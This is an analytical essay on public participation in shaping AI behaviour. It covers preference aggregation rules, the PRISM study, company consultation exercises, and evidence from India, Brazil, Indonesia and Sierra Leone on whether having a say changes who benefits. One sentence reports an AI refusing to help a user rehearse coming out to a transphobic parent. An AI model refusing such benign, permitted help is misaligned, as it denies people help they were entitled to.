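Preference aggregation, the step that turns many people's judgements into one decision, can matter as much as the choice of participants. Suppose a chatbot could answer a question about a religious custom with either a joke at the custom's expense or a plain explanation. On a scale from 0 to 1, the majority rates the joke 1.0 and the explanation 0.6, while a minority that practises the custom rates the joke 0 and the explanation 0.9.

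If the minority's share of the sample is *m*, the average rating of A is 1 − *m*, and the average rating of B is 0.6(1 − *m*) + 0.9*m*, which simplifies to 0.6 + 0.3*m*. The averages are equal when *m* is 0.4/1.3, or about 31%. The table compares three rules: choose the answer that most people prefer, the one with the higher average, or the one that the less satisfied group rates higher.

| Minority's share of the sample | Average for A | Average for B | Most votes | Higher average | Better for the worse-off group |
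|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.60 | A | A | A |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.63 | A | A | B |
| 20% | 0.80 | 0.66 | A | A | B |
| 40% | 0.60 | 0.72 | A | B | B |
| 60% | 0.40 | 0.78 | B | B | B |

Doubling the minority's share of the sample from 10% to 20% would not change the answer under the first two rules, but switching to the third rule would. Recruitment still matters under the third rule because no rule helps a group with nobody in the sample, but a few people can be enough.

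Many developers train models on comparisons rather than ratings. People choose the better of two answers, and a separate "reward model" learns to predict their choices. The usual formula, Bradley–Terry, gives answers A and B scores *a* and *b*, and sets the probability that someone prefers A to 1/(1 + e^−(*a* − *b*)). If 80% of people choose A, then *a* − *b* is the natural logarithm of 0.8/0.2, or about 1.39. A has the higher score as long as more than half the sample prefers it. In this example, pooled comparisons therefore work like a vote rather than an average, because they don't record how strongly the minority feels.

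Protecting the worse-off group gives 80% of people an answer they rate at 0.6 when they could have had one they rate at 1.0. It also relies on ratings meaning the same thing to different people. Someone who gives a 0 to a mildly irritating answer gets as much protection as someone who gives a 0 to a deeply insulting one. Participants who understood the rule would also have a reason to exaggerate.

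### Who is in the sample

In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) measured how much the choice of participants matters. In late 2023 they recruited 1,500 English-speaking online workers born in 75 countries. According to *PRISM-X* (2026), a follow-up on tailoring models to individual users, the British and American samples had 300 people each and matched the census by age, gender and ethnicity. Participants described their values and wrote a few sentences about how an AI model should behave. They then held 8,011 conversations with 21 models, some on any subject they liked and others on their values or a controversial topic. At the start of each conversation they usually saw answers from four models and rated each one.

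Model rankings differed widely by region. One model ranked seven places higher among participants from Africa than it did overall, and another ranked seven places lower among those from Asia. All the models are long out of date, but these differences are a reason not to assume that one country's favourite is everyone's.

Kirk and colleagues then ran a simulation in which a random group of participants' ratings picked one model for everyone, and checked how much everyone else liked it. Groups of 10 were more likely to pick a poor model than groups of 100. All-male groups tended to choose models that suited other people less well.

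In the American sample, groups of 100 white people picked models that were slightly better for the population as a whole than those picked by representative groups of the same size, but worse for non-white participants. A population average gives most weight to the largest group, so it can improve even when a smaller group is worse off.

No choice of sample would have pleased everyone. Even the most popular model had only a 45% chance of being an American participant's first choice when it appeared with three others. *PRISM-X* explores giving different people different models. This works for tone and length, but less well when one person's answer affects somebody else, such as when a user asks for help harassing a neighbour.

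### What people say they want

*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analyzes what the 1,500 PRISM participants wrote about how AI should behave. Truthfulness was the most requested quality, at 49%, and no other quality reached 25%.

Even people who wanted AI to be truthful disagreed about what that meant. Some wanted the expert consensus, others wanted to hear all sides and decide for themselves, and some wanted unpopular claims they thought other people were suppressing. A model that reported the expert consensus on a disputed subject would satisfy the first group and annoy the third.

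Other requests conflicted. About 15% of participants mentioned whether AI should seem human. Of these, 57% wanted it to and 33% did not. About 11% mentioned safeguards, with 65% of them in favour and 23% against. One participant objected when an AI refused to rehearse a conversation about coming out to a transphobic parent, a use that the people who write safeguards might not have thought of.

Many people also attached conditions, for example that a model should never be rude unless asked to be. One advantage of asking people for principles as well as ratings is that a written rule can record such conditions, which a choice between two answers can't.

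The percentages are approximate. Two people who sorted the same sample of responses agreed only moderately about which values each response expressed. Participants also wrote whatever came to mind first, so someone who didn't mention privacy may still care about it a great deal. All of them wrote in English, so PRISM can't show what people who speak only Hausa or Telugu would have asked for.

### Newer exercises by companies

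Public input has since grown and become more international, but it rarely has a clear effect on a model. The table draws on OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, the Collective Intelligence Project's *Global Dialogues Challenge*, and accounts by Anthropic (2026), Meta and the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026).

| Organiser and date | Participants | Subject | Effect on products or rules |
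|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | About 1,000 people living in 19 countries | Which of four answers to a sensitive prompt is best | Changes to its written rules |
| Anthropic, late 2025 | 51,993 people in the United States | Hopes and fears about AI, and who should govern it | No change to Claude announced with the results |
| Meta, 2023 | 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States | Principles for generative AI | None named by Meta |
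| Meta, 2024 | 887 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey | How AI agents should deal with users | None named by Meta |
| Meta and five other companies, November 2025 | 503 people in India and the United States | What AI agents should be allowed to do | None named by Meta |
| Meta, November 2025 | 319 people in the United States | AI glasses | None named by Meta |
| Collective Intelligence Project, 2025 | Thousands of people in over 70 countries | What people want from AI | Tests that developers can choose to use |

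OpenAI's exercise has the clearest link to a change in the rules. Its Model Spec publicly sets out how its models should behave. Participants ranked answers to prompts that OpenAI had selected, without ever reading the Spec, and OpenAI had one of its own models rank the same answers according to the Spec. People agreed with the model about 80% of the time. If that figure counts pairs of answers, random guessing would score 50%. The model had also been trained on human preferences, so some of the agreement may reflect that training rather than the Spec.

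Most of the disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. A researcher and an AI model separately turned the disagreements into proposals, and OpenAI decided which to accept after an internal review. The company didn't show participants the final proposals to check that it had understood their views. It also warned that public input was less likely to change the rules at the top of the Spec's hierarchy than those lower down.

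LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that OpenAI revised its guidance on political content. OpenAI rejected a proposal to allow tailored political content and deferred one about erotica, although participants had supported both. Its explanation is reasonable, though limited. Participants considered each prompt separately, and an answer that seems harmless in one conversation could be dangerous if someone used the same feature to send personalised propaganda to millions of voters.

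Participants in Meta's forums read briefing materials, discuss proposals in small groups, question experts, and answer the same survey before and after. In the forum on AI glasses, opposition to letting the AI control when the glasses record rose from 55% to 73%. About half of this increase matched a fall in the share of people with no opinion, and the rest matched falls in the shares who were neutral or in favour. Support for letting workplaces and schools set their own rules rose from 63% to 80%. Opinions given in a quick survey can therefore differ a lot from those people hold after a few hours of discussion, so an organiser's choice between the two methods partly determines the result.

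Meta attributes only one product change to its forums. A forum on harassment in virtual worlds contributed to its decision to offer creators a tool called mute assist. Meta says its forums often deal with long-term questions and that results can take time to appear.

Anthropic's survey was by far the largest of a general population, but its questions were more about AI policy than about how Claude should answer. The company also interviewed its own users in December 2025. AIScroll's *What 81,000 People Want from AI* reports that it interviewed 80,508 people in 159 countries and 70 languages. The interviews covered many more languages than PRISM, but everyone interviewed had already chosen to use Claude.

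The Collective Intelligence Project tries to influence developers from outside. *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* reports that nearly half the participants in a round of its Global Dialogues about AI agents wanted stricter rules for AI than for ordinary apps. *Democracy and AI* describes how the organisation turns answers from these dialogues into tests of AI models. Public tests let journalists and customers compare models, which puts some pressure on developers, though a developer can still ignore a bad score.

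### Being asked and having a say

Ordinary practice falls well short of the best-known exercises in public participation. Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025), in *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, compared official advice with what companies do by reading 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations, surveying 130 people who develop AI, and interviewing ten of them. Twenty-six of the organisations recommended involving outsiders to share decision-making power, but only 11% of the developers gave that as a reason for involving them. The developers' most common reasons were to understand what people needed and to make the product easier to use.

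In the survey, 28% of developers said that their system affected the general public, but only 4% had involved the public in developing it. Companies mostly brought people in to try a prototype, after someone had already decided what the system was for. None of the ten interviewees had worked out a system's purpose with its users. One described pressure from managers to "try and get the answers that we want".

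Three-quarters of the survey's respondents came from an online panel, and they worked on all kinds of AI, so the figures may not describe the largest AI companies. The interviewees seemed unusually keen to involve outsiders, which makes their accounts more striking.

Peter and Devlin summarise several critics who argue that consulting people without giving them authority does too little good and can do harm. Mona Sloane and colleagues warn of "participation-washing", in which a company looks inclusive while the people it consults supply cheap labour and have no real influence. Abeba Birhane and colleagues see participation as a way to move power from designers to the people a system affects, and by that standard a survey achieves very little. Delgado and colleagues reviewed 80 research projects that involved outsiders and found that most gave them no influence over the main objectives. Peter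 and Devlin place both PRISM and the public constitution at the consultative end of Delgado and colleagues' scale, and cite the single adopted principle as an example of what consultation leads to.

The researchers who ran these projects accept much of this. Kirk and colleagues call participation in PRISM "thin", partly because the people whose feedback makes models useful don't usually share in the profits. Huang and colleagues worry that their method could distract from the lack of public input into how AI companies are run.

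Consultation can supply information that a company lacks, even if the company keeps the final decision, as it did for the credit institutions in Denver. A thousand people picked by a survey firm have no mandate from anyone either, and it isn't obvious that a sample of Americans should be able to bind users in Kenya. The company also knows things that participants don't, such as how people have already abused a feature, and a court will hold the company responsible, not the participants. Peter and Devlin note that Delgado and colleagues themselves don't think handing over full ownership should always be the goal.

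These replies justify a company in sometimes overruling the public, but not in leaving the public unable to tell when it has done so. A company could promise in advance either to adopt any proposal with, say, 70% support in every group or to publish its reasons for refusing. OpenAI came fairly close to this by discussing proposals it had not adopted and releasing its data, though it made no commitment beforehand. Giving the public real authority would go further, and the best evidence about the effects of that comes from village councils and public budgets, not from AI.

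So far companies don't seem to have gained much legitimacy from asking the public. In Anthropic's survey, only 15% of Americans trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, compared with 20% for the federal government and 43% for independent experts. Nobody knows how many would have trusted the companies without any public consultation. But 71% wanted the government involved, and the most popular way to make AI serve humanity's interests was to hold companies legally liable for harm. Companies can't meet these demands by revising a chatbot's rules, because both would give somebody else authority over them.

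### When the majority is wrong

Giving the public real influence could make a model worse, partly because people would get some facts wrong. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale checked 50 of the PRISM conversations and found errors in nine of the 12 answers that made factual claims. In two cases the participant had chosen the answer with the most mistakes. Another participant dismissed accurate answers about COVID vaccines as propaganda. Training on choices like these could make a model less truthful, even though truthfulness is what people most often say they want.

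Developers can deal with much of this by asking the public about aims and leaving the facts to people who can check them. If participants ask for accurate medical advice, doctors can judge which answer is accurate. Aims and facts can't always be separated, because the choice between expert consensus and "all sides" is partly a choice of aims. This approach would still have prevented the two errors above.

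Illiberal views are harder to handle because no expert can look up the right answer. A majority might want a chatbot to mock a religious minority or refuse to discuss homosexuality. Huang and colleagues found little sign of this among their American participants, who mostly agreed with one another and whose constitution produced the less biased model. But the researchers had removed hateful statements before anyone could adopt them, and another sample, from the US or elsewhere, might have voted differently.

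The usual safeguard is to set limits that no vote can override, such as basic human rights. Anthropic's earlier constitution drew on the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which at least came from outside the company. But someone still has to interpret these limits, and the developers who do so can be illiberal or mistaken too. If a company can reject any result it dislikes by calling it a rights violation, the public has little influence.

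A rule that protects the worse-off group doesn't solve the problem, and can make it worse. Suppose answer A says plainly that a woman may refuse an arranged marriage, answer B is vaguer, and the minority that rates A 0 believes she may not refuse. The ratings are the same as in the religious joke example, so the rule again picks B. Ratings measure how much a group dislikes an answer, but not whether the answer harms that group or protects someone else from the group. An organiser could ask people for their reasons and give extra weight only to those who would suffer the harm themselves. Someone would then have to decide which claims of harm to accept, and in the exercises run so far that person would have worked for the organiser.

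## Whether having a say changes who benefits

How much a group benefits from AI depends on its access, the quality of the service, and its share of the income, and different people control each of these. Suppose a company gave a panel of Kenyan users real authority over its chatbot's rules, and the chatbot became safer and more useful in Kiswahili. How much Kenyans gained would still depend on how many of them could use it and who kept the money it made.

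People who argue for inclusion often treat having a say in AI development and benefiting from AI as the same thing. Lockwood (2026), in *Equity Bias*, argues that developers who draw on many kinds of knowledge are more likely to build systems with fair outcomes for everybody. Lockwood cites diagnostic tools that misdiagnosed women with liver disease at twice the rate of men, because men supplied most of the training data. People who know more about women's health could help fix that, but their knowledge wouldn't help a woman whose nearest clinic can't afford the tool.

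### Access, quality and income

To use an AI system, a person needs electricity, a device, a connection, a price they can afford, and a company willing to serve their country. Utilities, phone networks, governments and AI companies control these. The quality of the system depends mostly on its developers, with help from the researchers who test it. The income from AI goes to the owners of AI companies, chips and data centres, to workers whose skills AI makes more valuable, and to governments that can tax any of them.

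Safety researchers mostly affect the quality of AI systems and the harm those systems cause. They have little influence over prices, computing power, ownership or taxation, except when a safety rule makes a system more expensive or delays its release.

In an imaginary country, 20% of people can use an AI health adviser, and 60% of them get the help they need from it. The adviser therefore helps 12% of the population (0.2 × 0.6), while another 8% can use it but don't get the help they need.

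| Situation | Access | Success rate | Population served | Population failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 20% | 60% | 12% | 8% |
| Better quality | 20% | 90% | 18% | 2% |
| Wider access | 60% | 60% | 36% | 24% |
| Both | 60% | 90% | 54% | 6% |

Wider access helps four times as many additional people as better quality does, but it also triples the number of people the adviser fails. That may be acceptable if a failure means a useless answer, but if it means a dangerous one, the government should probably insist on better quality first.

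The comparison also depends on the starting point. If 90% of people already had access, improving the success rate from 60% to 90% would raise the share served from 54% to 81%, while giving the other 10% access would raise it only to 60%. Safety research can therefore do most for people who already have access.

The table leaves out income. Suppose the adviser saves each family it helps $100 a year in clinic fees and charges $90, so the family keeps $10. If a competitor forced the price down to $20, the family would keep $80 for the same advice.

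### Who can use AI now

Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) estimated AI use from the company's own data, adjusted for differences in devices and internet access. In the second half of 2025, about 24.7% of working-age people in the Global North used generative AI, compared with 14.1% in the Global South, a loose name for the lower- and middle-income countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific. The figure was 64% in the United Arab Emirates and about 28% in the United States. There is reason for some caution about the exact numbers, because use has grown since and Microsoft sells AI. But if access depended mostly on having AI researchers nearby, the United States would rank near the top.

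Internet access is a tighter limit in the poorest countries. The International Telecommunication Union, the UN's communications agency, estimated in *Facts and Figures 2025* that 94% of people in high-income countries were online, compared with 23% in low-income countries. Even a perfect online health adviser could therefore directly serve fewer than a quarter of people in low-income countries.

Ownership of AI data centres is more concentrated than their use. In their *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026), the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance, two coalitions of campaigners, say that American and Chinese companies control over 90% of AI data-centre capacity. People in Nairobi can use an American data centre, but its owner sets the price and collects the profit.

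### When different people control the budget

No trial seems to have tested whether giving a group authority over an AI system makes its members better off. Development economists have studied the same question for wells, roads and clinics, where they can count what each group received.

The clearest case is India, where a 1993 constitutional amendment required states to give village councils more control over spending and to reserve a third of council head posts for women. Each council covers about 10,000 people in several villages. Officials listed the councils by serial number and reserved every third post, so the choice of which councils had to have a woman as head was effectively random. *Women as Policy Makers* (Chattopadhyay and Duflo, 2004) compared what 265 councils in West Bengal and Rajasthan then built.

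To find out what women and men wanted, the researchers counted the formal requests that villagers had made to their councils. In both states, women asked about drinking water more often than men did, and women were the ones who had to fetch it. In West Bengal, women, who did most of the paid work on the roads, also asked for roads more often than men did. In Rajasthan, where men travelled to look for work while women stayed closer to home, men asked for roads more often.

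Spending followed the women's requests in both states. In West Bengal, villages had an average of 23.8 new or repaired water facilities where the post of council head was reserved for a woman, and 14.7 where it was open to anyone. In Rajasthan the figures were 7.3 and 4.7. Roads were better in the reserved villages in West Bengal, where 41% were in good condition compared with 23% in the other villages, but slightly worse in Rajasthan, at 90% compared with 98%. If female heads had simply been more honest or hard-working, roads should have improved in both states.

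The female heads were no more responsive than other heads to complaints from women in a particular village, but their own priorities resembled those of other women. In Rajasthan, spending changed when a woman was in charge, even though village women didn't attend more meetings or make more complaints.

In West Bengal, these heads had about seven years of schooling, compared with ten for the other heads, and 43% said their spouse helped them, compared with 13%. Critics had worried that husbands would make the decisions. Some husbands may have done so, but if most had, spending under these heads should have been more like spending under male heads.

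In West Bengal, the councils with reserved posts had more water facilities, but 67% of them had an informal school, against 82% of the other councils. Men had asked for education more often than women. So the reform moved a limited budget towards women's priorities. Whether it made a village better off overall depends on how much a well is worth compared with a school.

West Bengal had already tried a weaker reform, reserving a third of ordinary council seats for women from 1993. Women's share of members rose to 36%, but only 196 of 3,324 councils chose a woman as head. This disappointed observers, because head was the only post with effective power. Nobody tested the effect of reserving ordinary seats experimentally, but the patent research found a similar difference between women who led teams and women in supporting roles.

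Brazil gave many more people some control over budgets. In participatory budgeting, which became famous in Porto Alegre, residents meet in neighbourhood assemblies, list the public works they want and elect representatives. Those representatives negotiate the investment plan with the mayor's staff, using weights that favour poorer areas and places that lack a service. By 2004, about 30% of Brazilians lived in municipalities that used some version of it.

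Gonçalves (2013), in *The Effects of Participatory Budgeting on Municipal Expenditures and Infant Mortality*, followed Brazilian municipalities from 1990 to 2004. Those that adopted participatory budgeting moved an extra two or three percentage points of their budgets into health and sanitation, without spending significantly more overall. Infant deaths fell by one or two per 1,000. Sanitation plausibly links participatory budgeting to the fall in deaths, because dirty water is especially dangerous to babies and the budgeting assemblies regularly made water and sewers a top priority.

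Researchers writing for Good Authority, a political science site, estimate that infant mortality was almost 20% lower in municipalities that had used participatory budgeting for more than eight years. This evidence is weaker than India's because mayors chose whether to adopt the system. The early adopters came from the left-wing Workers' Party, and a mayor who wanted to spend more on poor neighbourhoods might have done so without assemblies. The researchers also found that the system had more influence under Workers' Party mayors, which suggests that the mayors deserve some of the credit.

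The term "participatory budgeting" also came to describe quite different things. *When Labels Lose Their Meaning* separates full programmes from those that mainly hold assemblies with no connection to budget decisions, and finds that spending and services changed largely in the full programmes. *Public engagement for public health* (2020) similarly found a larger fall in infant mortality where the programme was institutionalised. Committed mayors may be more likely to set up the full version, so the comparison probably overstates how much the rules achieved.

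### Liking a decision and gaining from it

People may also become much happier with a decision that has hardly changed. *Direct Democracy and Local Public Goods* (Olken, 2010) reports an experiment in 49 Indonesian villages that were applying for public works funding. Each village proposed two projects, one from everyone and one from its women. Olken randomly assigned villages to choose their projects either at the usual meetings, attended mostly by officials and neighbourhood representatives, or by direct vote. MIT News reported that about 80% of villagers voted, roughly 20 times the usual attendance at a meeting.

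Voting made almost no difference to the type of project chosen for the whole village. Roads and bridges were 59% of the choices in villages that voted and 61% in villages that held meetings. But across the village-wide and women's projects, voting raised the share of people who said the choice matched their wishes by 21 percentage points, and the share who were satisfied with the programme by 13 points. Most of this increase remained after Olken allowed for what the project was, where it was, and whether it was the respondent's favourite. Only women voted on the women's project, and only women became clearly more satisfied with it.

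The vote put more of the women's projects in poorer hamlets, the small settlements that make up a village. But the types of project moved closer to what village leaders preferred, such as roads. Olken's explanation is that the vote didn't change how each hamlet drew up its list of options, and leaders may have had more influence over the lists in poor hamlets. A woman there might have wanted a well, but she would rather vote for a road nearby than a well two kilometres away.

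Olken collected people's opinions before construction began, and many proposals never received funding. The results therefore show what villagers chose and how they felt about it, but not whether anyone's life improved.

*Localizing Development*, Mansuri and Rao's World Bank review of almost 500 studies, also found that communities tend to be more satisfied with decisions they take part in, even if the result doesn't change or isn't what they said they wanted. So when participants in a company's consultation about AI say in a survey that they valued being asked, their answers are good evidence that they valued it, but not that they received a better or cheaper service.

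Satisfaction can still have practical effects. In Olken's experiment, voting raised the share of villagers who said they would contribute labour, money or materials to the project by 17 percentage points.

### How local elites keep control

Elite capture happens when rich or well-connected people take over a process meant to serve everybody. It doesn't require theft. For example, a poor farmer may be unable to spare an afternoon for a meeting, and the schoolteacher who can attend may sincerely think the village needs a better road to the school.

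According to *Localizing Development*, the people who take part in local projects tend to be richer, better educated, male and politically connected. They capture more of the benefits in places that are remote, poor or very unequal. The weakest communities may also get nothing if they have to compete for money by writing applications. A scheme that offered free computing power to anyone who could write a ten-page proposal in English would probably have the same fault.

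Powerful people can also adapt to new rules. In one Indonesian village, the head had planned to use the meeting to get a project for Hamlet Five, whose votes he needed in the next election. When Olken's experiment replaced the meeting with a vote, the head persuaded people in Hamlet Four to vote for Hamlet Five's project by promising to lobby the district government for a road for them.

Sheely (2015) found something similar in a randomised experiment in Kenya. When an environmental organisation encouraged people to attend a local government planning meeting, many more did. But the government was no more likely to adopt the projects that citizens had requested or the organisation preferred. The final plans departed from citizens' requests in different ways than before, which suggests that officials had found new ways to keep control.

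In Sierra Leone, a programme called GoBifo tried to change both who had influence in villages and what the villages built. Casey, Glennerster and Miguel (2011), in *Reshaping Institutions*, studied 236 communities. A randomly chosen half took part, and the rest received nothing. Each participating community received about $4,700 for local projects and months of help from facilitators, who insisted that women and young people attend meetings and help manage the work.

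After four years, the programme had improved public facilities and economic activity by an average of 0.27 standard deviations. If villages follow a bell curve, that is enough to move a middle-ranked village above 61% of the others. The share of villages with a community centre rose by 24 percentage points. Little money went missing, and the benefits were spread fairly evenly.

The researchers then tested whether villages had also changed how they made decisions. They gave each community a choice between two gifts and counted who spoke at the meeting about it. Women in GoBifo villages were no more likely to speak than women elsewhere. They also offered every village vouchers for cheap building materials, which it could use only if it raised some money itself. The vouchers were used by 62 of the 118 GoBifo villages and 64 of the 118 others. Chiefs and male elders still had as much control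 as before.

The old elite stayed in charge but didn't take most of the benefits, perhaps because of close supervision by programme staff, who visited regularly. The experiment can't show what the rules on inclusion contributed, because every village that had them also received a grant. Casey and colleagues thought the money was the most likely reason for the better buildings.

*Long Run Effects of Aid* (Casey, Glennerster and colleagues, 2021) measured the programme's effects 11 years after it began. About two-thirds of the improvement in facilities and economic activity remained, at 0.20 standard deviations. The effect on local institutions was 0.06, which the researchers considered too small to matter much in practice. Policymakers in Sierra Leone had predicted about 0.25. People who run participatory programmes may easily overestimate how much those programmes change the balance of power.

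A further experiment in the same communities suggests that some villages needed expertise more than a greater say in decisions. *Skill Versus Voice in Local Development*, by Casey, Glennerster and colleagues, studied a competition for infrastructure grants that required a fairly technical proposal. Chiefs rarely delegated the proposal to the most capable people in their villages, even where GoBifo had promoted inclusion. When the researchers publicly encouraged chiefs to delegate, villages' results in the competition improved by about one standard deviation.

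Across these cases, authority seems most likely to affect who gets what when it covers both the options and the money, and lasts longer than one project. Indonesian voters made the final choice between projects, but had little more control than before over which projects were listed. Committees in Sierra Leone managed a small grant while the chief still controlled land, labour and the local court. The Indian council heads and the Brazilian representatives influenced regular public budgets, which may be why more changed there. This pattern comes from comparing very different countries, though, and nobody has tested it in a single experiment.

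### International AI bodies

Countries outside the main centres of AI have gained seats in international discussions since 2023. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which has 40 members from around the world. They serve three-year terms as individuals rather than government representatives, and no more than two can share a nationality or employer. The Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against.

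The panel reviews research on the risks, opportunities and effects of AI, but its reports may not prescribe policy. It presents them to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum the General Assembly created at the same time as the panel, which first met in July 2026. Every UN member state can take part, along with companies, researchers and campaigners. The Dialogue can't make binding rules, and neither body can set prices, impose taxes or distribute computers. Their members can influence what governments hear about AI, but they can't decide how governments or companies spend their money.

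Two campaign groups, the Global Digital Justice Forum and Global South Alliance, asked the Dialogue for more than seats. They wanted investment in public computing power for the whole world, legal responsibility for companies' conduct, and a larger contribution from countries with more responsibility and resources. They object that poorer countries supply labour, minerals, land and energy for AI without the power to shape it or benefit from it. Nearly all these demands concern ownership, money or law, and a safety researcher has no more control over those than any other citizen.

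The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has led the *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific review, since governments commissioned it in 2023. More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated people to advise on it. Like the UN panel, the report doesn't recommend particular policies.

The first full edition of the International AI Safety Report, in January 2025, had a section on the gap between countries in AI research and development. The 2026 edition had a narrower scope and no such section, although it noted that more than half the population used AI in some countries, while probably less than 10% did across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Having an international advisory panel was evidently not enough to keep the distribution of AI's benefits prominent in the report.

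The national AI institutes are a smaller group with more technical ability. Their network started in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kenya was the only African member, and none came from Latin America. The network is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members test models together and compare methods, and some have agreements with companies to examine models before release. These agreements are mostly voluntary, and they cover safety and security rather than prices.

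It is hard to find a decision by any of these bodies that wider membership clearly changed. The best candidate may be the joint test of safeguards in ten languages, which included Kiswahili, perhaps because Kenya was a member. But the institutes also tested Telugu, which is spoken mainly in India, and India was not a founding member, so a country did not need a seat for its language to be tested. Even if Kenya got Kiswahili included, the immediate gain was information about the quality of the safeguards in that language.

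The UN forums include almost every country but have little influence over AI companies, and the country with most of the leading AI companies voted against the scientific panel. The institutes have closer relationships with developers but far fewer members. An official from Malawi can speak at the Dialogue about a model that a few richer countries may already have tested.

These bodies are also young, and international influence is often slow and hard to trace. A panel's report might persuade a finance minister to pay for computing power three years later without anyone recording the connection. A lottery like India's could provide better evidence. A fund that gave out computing power through regional committees could choose at random which committees must have a chair from an under-represented group. Researchers could then compare who received the computing power and what they used it for.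 Comparing committees with the same budget would keep differences in money from hiding the effect of the chair.

### Cheap access or a voice

Someone who cares mainly about fair distribution could reasonably conclude that making safety research more diverse is the wrong way to achieve it. In the example of the health adviser, connecting more people did far more than improving the answers. In Sierra Leone, villages gained lasting buildings, but who had influence changed very little. Meetings also take time from people who have little to spare, whereas a lower price helps people who never attend one.

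A donor with $1 million could pay for ten research fellowships at $100,000 each, or give 100,000 people $10 each towards an internet connection. The fellowships might do more good in total, for example if one fellow discovered a dangerous fault in a system that millions of people use. But that would be a reason to fund them for safety, and the benefits would go to whoever used the system, while the internet subsidy would reach the intended group directly.

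Companies have also widened access without giving new users any authority, and doing so did not require more diverse laboratories. They offer free chatbots, which hundreds of millions of people use, to gain customers, data or a lead over their rivals. Developers release some models for anyone to download, which lets a business in Lagos use one without paying for a licence, though it still has to pay for computing power.

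The main reply is that excluded groups seldom win money or cheap services without some political power. Research by Rohini Pande, cited by Chattopadhyay and Duflo, found that Indian states that reserved more assembly seats for disadvantaged minorities also directed more public money to those minorities. In Brazil, the shift towards sanitation came with a new budgeting process. Somebody has to demand redistribution, and the people who would pay for it usually have more influence than those who would benefit.

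A free service is also easy to withdraw. A company can start charging, remove features or leave a country when its priorities change, and users with no say can do little except complain. The service may also not suit their needs. For example, a government could buy every farmer access to a chatbot that works well only in English, which would be of little use to farmers who speak only Hausa. Consulting a few Hausa speakers early on could prevent this mistake.

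Participation and resources may also work better together. Mansuri and Rao report that community health groups had almost no effect on health by themselves, but when combined with trained staff or better clinics, they led to larger falls in infant and maternal deaths than the staff or clinics did alone. For AI, this suggests both paying for access and asking local people how to provide it. It also suggests that consultation without a budget will probably disappoint.

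The reply is a stronger argument for political power than for diversity in research. Joining an interpretability team in Berkeley doesn't give a Nigerian researcher a say in Nigeria's electricity prices or in how the United States taxes AI companies. Parliaments, finance ministries, competition authorities and company boards have the most influence over those decisions.

The link between having a say and benefiting is also weaker across countries than within them. Indian village councils and Brazilian city governments controlled budgets that they could spend on the people who had gained a say. There is no world government to tax AI profits and spend the money on clinics in Malawi. In February 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called for a global fund of $3 billion to build AI skills and provide data and affordable computing power in developing countries. More than six billion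 people live in those countries, so the fund would amount to less than 50 cents per person.

Poorer countries have some bargaining power, because companies want their customers, minerals and data. Several governments could buy AI services together and ask for a lower price, much as hospitals do with medicines. Safety research could also help with distribution by giving governments evidence to use in negotiations. A health ministry with its own test results, for example, could show that a chatbot gave worse advice in Kiswahili than in English, and refuse to pay the full price until the developer fixed the problem.
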